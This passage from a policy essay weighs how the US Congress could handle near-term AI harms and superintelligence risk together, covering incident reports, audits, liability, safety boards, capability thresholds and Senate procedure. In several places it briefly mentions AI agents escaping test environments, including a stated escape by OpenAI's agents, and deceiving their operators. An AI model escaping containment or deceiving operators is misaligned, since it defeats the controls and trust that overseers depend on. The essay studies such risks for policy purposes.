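She can now pass both bills if she starts with the children's bill, but starting with the frontier bill would leave her with two favours and the children's bill would fail.

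Passing the first law can also make the second harder to pass. Suppose she wins the president's signature on the children's bill by offering preemption, which saves one favour and leaves her with six. AI companies now have less reason to accept audits, and three senators withdraw their support for the frontier bill. That bill now needs eleven favours, so she can't pass it.

For the Congress that meets in January 2027, the best first step is probably a modest law on frontier AI that requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Wiblin sees signs that both measures might attract enough votes to override a veto, though he is less sure of them than of stronger limits on chip exports. If they can't attract enough votes, Congress would do better to pass a law on scams or children's safety that also pays for technical staff than to spend the session on a strict frontier bill that the president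 will veto.

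## Can institutions be arranged so that both risks are handled?

When a legislature passes a law on one AI risk first, people exposed to the other must still wait for protection. Politicians and researchers have suggested several ways to shorten that wait, from laws that address both risks to faster voting rules. Each eases a shortage of attention, agenda space, political capital or expert staff, but often worsens another of these shortages. Governments have tried few of these ideas on AI, so most of the evidence comes from policy on aviation, banking, military bases and climate.

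### Measures that work against both risks

According to AP, the leading proposals for the next Congress include mandatory incident reports and continuous independent evaluation. Either could catch both a chatbot that endangers children and a model that escapes its developer's control. Legal protection for whistleblowers and liability, which makes companies pay for damage they cause, could also help address both problems. A single law against both risks needs only one place on the agenda, but its definitions determine how much of each risk it covers.

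American aviation has used confidential incident reports since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons, and the regulator usually waives penalties for honest mistakes. Reporting works because a pilot knows when two aircraft have nearly collided. Similarly, an engineer can often tell when an AI agent has left its test environment. But nobody at a bank notices an incident when a program turns down one qualified applicant, because the unfairness appears only across thousands of decisions.

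Incident reports would also save legislators some attention. After nationwide technology outages in November 2026, Chuck Schumer asked the Trump administration to investigate and report to Congress by 1 December, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). If companies had a standing duty to report, Congress wouldn't have to start without information after each failure.

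Auditors can find harm that nobody has noticed, but the two risks need different audits. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group. If a program selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the women's ratio is 0.6:

0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.6

Testing whether an AI agent deceives its operators takes much more time than auditing hiring software for bias, and it takes different skills. Even the simpler bias audits have a poor record. New York City has a law requiring them, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

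Whistleblower protection needs few government staff because employees find the problems. In 2021 Frances Haugen disclosed Facebook's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. An employee at an AI company could similarly disclose that managers had skipped a safety test. But employees can report only what they know, and a hospital that buys a biased program may have nobody who understands how it works.

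Liability leaves much of the work to courts, so officials don't have to decide which harm deserves their time. Chris Van Hollen wants the law to make clear that companies are liable for risks from internal development, IBTimes UK reports, including models they never plan to release. That could cover an escape during testing. But liability gives companies too little reason for care when the damage could exceed everything they own. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $5 billion:

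0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

The company therefore has a twentieth of the financial incentive it should have. After human extinction, there would be nobody left to sue.

| Measure | Near-term harms it covers | Superintelligence risk it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Dangerous advice to a child; AI-enabled security breaches | Escapes from tests; help with making weapons | Bias that shows up only in statistics; failures nobody notices |
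| Independent audits | Biased hiring or lending; weak child-safety settings | Dangerous capabilities; poor safeguards | Dangers nobody can yet test for; misuse after the audit |
| Whistleblower protection | Research on harm that a company hides | Skipped tests; concealed incidents | Anything employees don't know |
| Liability | Injuries and discrimination, if the victim can identify who is responsible | Disasters small enough for the company to pay for | Anonymous scammers; victims who never find out; extinction |

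None of the four does much about job loss or electricity bills, which can result from AI that works exactly as its makers intended.

Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework addresses both risks in one plan. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), its federal standards for frontier models would cover loss of control, with continuous testing, independent audits and incident reports. The framework treats children's use of AI, worker training and "consequential decisions" as separate topics, and a committee aide said it might become more than one bill. If it does, combining the risks would save much less space on the legislative agenda. But a combined bill faces the opponents of each part, as Utah's HB 286 did.

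### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reason

Supporters of a combined measure don't have to agree on which risk matters more. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in 1995 that judges with different theories of justice can still agree on how to decide a case, which he called an incompletely theorised agreement. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using such agreements for AI policy when a problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. For example, two people can support the same limits on publishing dangerous AI research, one because criminals could use it and the other because they worry about who might build advanced systems with it years later.

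Stix and Maas also suggest rules on military AI, disinformation and technology that manipulates people. Their main reason for cooperation is political. Policymakers may treat experts who quarrel in public as rival interest groups. A joint proposal takes less of policymakers' attention because they have only one proposal to consider, and a wider group of supporters should reduce the political capital needed to pass a bill.

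Historical cases suggest, but don't prove, that rival camps have more influence on policy when they cooperate. Opponents of anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers argued bitterly in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to influence policy. But the two cases differed in many other ways. For example, the Soviet Union and the United States had their own reasons to limit an expensive arms race, regardless of how well the opponents cooperated.

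In 2018, Baum made a related proposal, suggesting that people worried about present AI and people worried about future AI could support the same research, professional norms and policies to make AI benefit society. He expected that in practice they would often emphasise near-term AI, because policymakers were more interested in it. People worried about superintelligence would then benefit from that existing interest. After the alarm of September 2026, supporters of near-term rules could sometimes benefit from interest in superintelligence in the same way.

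Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle. Supporters may not know where their agreement ends until a new question exposes it, and they may stop discussing their differences too early, missing a better policy. They also risk agreeing only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI". Stix and Maas therefore recommend agreeing on specific measures, such as certification with named safety tests.

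Trouble is likely to start when someone has to name the tests. Suppose a law pays for 1,000 hours of auditing a year. Everyone who voted for "independent audits" is happy until someone has to divide those hours between testing for biased decisions and testing for loss of control. The supporters have postponed the choice between the two risks and left it to the people who carry out the law.

Congress had a similar problem with data centres in 2026. The House voted 417 to 3 for a bill requiring states to consider making data centres pay for the electricity costs they cause. Senate Democrats blocked it because states could consider the idea and then do nothing, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). Schumer called the bill "optional". Almost everyone agreed that households shouldn't pay for data centres, but that didn't settle who had to do what. The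 agreement still had some value, because the Senate passed a stronger provision in November as part of the energy bill.

Democrats could also seek an agreement with the White House. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that they might do well to align their proposals with its March framework, though he doubted they could then convince voters that they had addressed every concern. AP doesn't list preventing loss of control among the framework's goals, so an agreement on those goals alone would help only with near-term harms.

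### Do near-term harms make catastrophe more likely?

Putting near-term harms first would be easier to defend if reducing them also made a catastrophe less likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that some effects of existing AI may be what the philosopher Toby Ord calls "risk factors". A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond, without being an existential catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

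In one route that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, social media software promotes angry posts, which can divide voters. Those voters then elect representatives unwilling to compromise, and a divided legislature struggles to pass laws against any danger. False claims on social media can also make people refuse vaccines in a pandemic. In another route, competition over AI makes governments and companies hurry, so developers neglect safety as they approach general intelligence. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively consider rivalry between states especially important because it affects five of the six sources of catastrophe in their diagram.

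If AI's effects on social media make politicians less willing to compromise, every later bill will take more political capital to pass, whichever risk it addresses. A law that reduced polarisation would help with both risks. But nobody has shown that legislators know how to write one, and a bill to change what people read online would probably start a fight over free speech.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present all this as a hypothesis and don't estimate how strong any route is. Their routes also give little reason to think that many of the near-term harms legislators discuss, such as biased hiring software or a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice, make extinction more likely. Rivalry between states matters in their account, but diplomats may be able to do more about it than a committee writing consumer protection laws.

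The invented comparison of a scam law and a frontier-model law, which the frontier-model law won by 500 units of benefit to 400, shows how large the effect would have to be. If the scam law also removed 0.2% of the 100,000 units of expected harm from catastrophe, and waiting again lost half of that benefit, the two laws would be equal:

400 + (100,000 × 0.002 × 0.5) = 500

The frontier-model law removed 1%, so the scam law would have to do a fifth as much against catastrophe as a law written for that purpose. That seems too much to expect of a rule on voice cloning, but a law that made power grids harder to hack might manage it. Such overlap would reduce the damage from having to choose, but it wouldn't give policymakers more time, staff or votes.

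### Handing the problem to a permanent body

IBTimes UK reports that Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim back a bill to create a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department. Congress would have to find floor time only once, and the board's staff could then follow AI full-time. Delegation mainly saves legislators' attention. It can also ease the shortage of experts, but only if the board has enough money to hire them.

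Closing military bases is a well-known example of successful delegation. Members of Congress agreed that the country had too many bases but fought to keep the ones in their own districts, and after a 1977 law made closures harder, no major base closed for about a decade. Congress then let an independent commission draw up lists of bases to close. From 1991 the president had to accept or reject each list as a whole, and Congress could stop it only by passing a resolution against all of it, which it never did. Members could vote against a closure in their own district without preventing it, which saved them a great deal of political capital.

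Congress had already agreed on the goal of closing bases and needed help only with choosing which ones. It hasn't agreed on how strict AI rules should be. Members who oppose limits on frontier models have little reason to give a board power to impose them. They might accept a board that only investigates incidents and makes recommendations, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. Such a board would take less political capital to create, but Congress or another agency would still have to act on its findings.

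Founding a body doesn't guarantee that it will work. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate industrial accidents, but the board didn't start operating until 1998 because it had no funding. In 2010 Congress created an expert board to propose Medicare savings if spending grew too fast. It never had any members, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

Funding an agency outside the yearly spending bills gives it some protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so its supporters don't have to win a funding vote every year. But in July 2025 Congress lowered the cap on that money from 12% to 6.5% of a measure of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses.

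An AI board would also have to decide which risk to work on. FEMA's experience with terrorism shows how a new priority can take over an agency's budget, and Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its work when it turned towards security. Congress could give each risk its own division and budget line, so that the board's head couldn't move all the money after one frightening week. But separate budgets would also stop the head from moving engineers quickly if a model escaped.

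Having outsiders do some of the testing could help. The aide who explained Cantwell's framework to Roll Call suggested that government security experts might test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, while independent testers check whether agents deceive their operators. The government's specialists could then focus on work that requires secret information. The government would still need staff who can tell a good outside test from a bad one.

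### Rules that wait for a threshold

Legislators can also pass a strict rule now that takes effect only when an AI system reaches a certain level of capability. Congress then doesn't have to find time for a vote in the middle of an emergency. Under Cantwell's framework, for example, systems that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that could bypass safety controls, would get closer review than other frontier models.

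A threshold can also make a bill easier to pass, because legislators who disagree about the future can vote for the same text. Suppose a rule would cost companies $10 billion once it applied. A senator who thinks there is a 5% chance of any model reaching the threshold in the next decade expects it to cost them only $0.5 billion:

0.05 × $10 billion = $0.5 billion

Her colleague, who puts the chance at 80%, expects to need the rule and wants it ready. This arrangement works only if the threshold is above what existing models can do. OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test, so companies might expect Cantwell's closer review to apply to them immediately and oppose it as they would any other rule.

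The threshold also has to measure the right thing. The FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act both set thresholds by the number of computing operations used to train a model, which is fairly easy to check but only a rough guide to danger. Testing for a dangerous capability is more direct, but testers may find the capability late. American bank regulators have had a similar problem with late detection. Since 1991 they have had to take stronger action as a bank's capital falls below set levels. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that this rule hadn't prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis, partly because capital tends to fall after a bank is already in trouble. An AI model might likewise become dangerous during training, months before anyone tests it.

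Congress may also cancel a rule once it starts to hurt. A 1997 law cut the fees Medicare paid doctors whenever spending grew faster than a target. When large cuts came due, doctors objected, and Congress postponed them 17 times between 2003 and 2014 before repealing the formula. AI companies would have at least as much money as doctors had to fight a rule that stopped a valuable model. The default would still favour safety, because the rule would apply unless the companies got Congress to pass a new law in time. Doctors got such laws year after year, but most members of both parties already wanted to stop the cuts.

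### A faster way through the Senate

AP reports that Phil Aroneanu, who runs the campaign group Irreplaceable, has suggested halting frontier AI development to give Congress more time to write good laws. But Congress would first have to agree on the halt, which would take more political capital than passing most of those laws.

Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, want to save time by changing the Senate's rules. Opponents of a bill can now force a vote on ending debate both before the Senate takes it up and before final passage. The senators would abolish the first vote and keep the second, according to the Office of Senator Merkley's *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to “Save the Senate”* (2026). Roll Call's *‘Save the Senate’?* (2026) adds that they would shorten debate and remove the one-day wait before a vote to end it.

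Their plan would create two faster routes for bipartisan bills that a committee has approved. The first would let a bill pass with two-thirds of the vote. The second, reserved for bills Roll Call describes as "robustly bipartisan," would let senators amend a bill and pass it by a simple majority. The sponsors say such bills would be "eligible" for these routes, which does not guarantee each one a vote.

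A third route, which would let the Senate take up, amend and pass a bipartisan spending bill in two days, might help AI legislation indirectly. Congress has to pass spending bills, and it again faced a deadline, December 11, 2026, to avoid a partial government shutdown. If the Senate passed these bills faster, leaders would have more floor time for AI legislation, though they might use it for housing or appointments instead.

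The two-thirds route would probably help near-term measures most. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in 2024, but it didn't become law, and an objection blocked another attempt to pass it quickly in autumn 2026, KUNC reports. Under the two-thirds route, it could pass despite that objection if it had committee approval and similar support. A frontier-model bill backed only by Democrats would fall short of two-thirds, as it would in a veto override. Ted Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, but he hasn't promised to vote for any particular bill. The simple-majority route would help more, depending on how much Republican support counts as "robustly bipartisan".

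House members can already force a floor vote on a bill that its committee or the leadership has held back, if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. In 2024 they used one to get a vote on higher Social Security benefits for some public workers. The House passed the bill by 327 votes to 75, and it became law. Most petitions fail, partly because members of the majority party who sign are defying their own leaders. The Social Security bill also had millions of identifiable beneficiaries, which a law to reduce superintelligence risk would lack.

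Bringing a bill to the Senate floor doesn't resolve disagreements about it. Republican leaders brought the weak data-centre bill to the floor without a Senate hearing, and Democrats blocked it. A new Senate rule also wouldn't secure the president's signature. Merkley and Daines's proposal would mainly help bills that have wide support but low priority, such as the antitrust bill that Van Hollen cites, which never got a Senate vote in 2022.

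Their plan would also give committees more influence, since bills would need committee approval to use the faster routes. Legislative Procedure, a website about congressional rules, objects that the reforms would limit debate and individual senators' ability to offer amendments, moving power from the whole Senate to some of its members. This could especially hurt bills on loss of control of AI, because the subject isn't any committee's main business.

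Changing the rules takes political capital too. Ending debate on a change to the Senate's rules requires two-thirds of the senators voting, unless a majority sets a new precedent to get around that requirement. Merkley irritated colleagues whose votes he needed by blocking a vote on changes to November's energy bill (Political Wire, *Merkley Irks Colleagues Amid Push to Change Rules*, 2026). Van Hollen endorsed the plan but lost the leadership election to Schumer. Daines was still promoting it in early December (Ambarian, *As Senate tenure ends, Daines advocates reforms to chamber's rules*, 2026), but he retires in January. In October, Roll Call considered the plan unlikely to succeed soon, and its prospects have since worsened.

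### What special committees have achieved

A special committee on AI would give legislators a place to consider both risks together. In a letter to the two leadership candidates, Hickenlooper (2026) mentioned young people's jobs, families' energy bills, farmers' water and the danger of a catastrophic incident. He asked the Senate to consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with AI, which he thought could keep a "constant spotlight" on it. Such a committee would mainly help with attention, but it could also help with expertise if it had money for technical staff.

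The House has twice set up a separate committee on climate change. Speaker Nancy Pelosi created the first, on energy and global warming, in 2007, partly because John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee and represented a car-making district in Michigan, was cautious about climate rules. Dingell objected, and the new committee got no power to approve bills. It held dozens of hearings, and Republicans closed it when they took control of the House in 2011.

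In June 2009 the House passed a major climate bill by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill came from Energy and Commerce, where Henry Waxman had replaced Dingell as chair a few months earlier, rather than from the select committee. Ed Markey, who chaired the select committee, also led the Energy and Commerce subcommittee responsible for climate policy. He may have used what he learned at the select committee's hearings, but he needed his subcommittee post to write the bill.

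The second climate committee ran from 2019 to 2023, again without power to approve bills. Its Democrats published a plan of more than 500 pages in 2020 and later counted hundreds of their recommendations in new laws. Standing committees wrote those laws, and many of the ideas predated the plan, so it's hard to tell how much the climate committee added. At least it had a plan ready when Democrats won the presidency and the Senate, which saved other committees some work.

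The House committee on China shows that a select committee without legislative power can sometimes get a bill passed quickly. On 5 March 2024 its leaders introduced a bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or face a ban. Energy and Commerce, a standing committee, approved it 50 to 0 two days later, and the House passed it the following week. In April it became law as part of a foreign aid package. The select committee's leaders had brought together a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, and Energy and Commerce was willing to help. An AI committee couldn't count on such help if its plans threatened the standing committees' jurisdiction.

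House leaders have occasionally gone further and used a special committee to assemble one bill from the work of several other committees. In 1977 Speaker Tip O'Neill did this with President Jimmy Carter's energy plan. Five standing committees worked on its parts to a deadline, a special committee put them together, and the House passed the result less than four months after Carter announced the plan. The Senate then split the plan up, and Congress took more than a year longer to finish. In 2002 a select committee of House leaders used the same approach for the law creating the Department of Homeland Security, and the House passed its bill within six weeks of setting up the committee.

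Those committees saved agenda space because they could bring a finished bill to the floor. The AI proposals are more modest. Hickenlooper says his committee would complement the others, and Van Hollen would leave legislation to the existing committees, so both plans are closer to the climate committees. Senators could instead ask for a committee that can bring a bill to the floor, and set the standing committees a deadline for their parts on children, jobs and frontier models. But in 1977 and 2002 the House leadership already wanted a bill, and it used the committee to deliver one.
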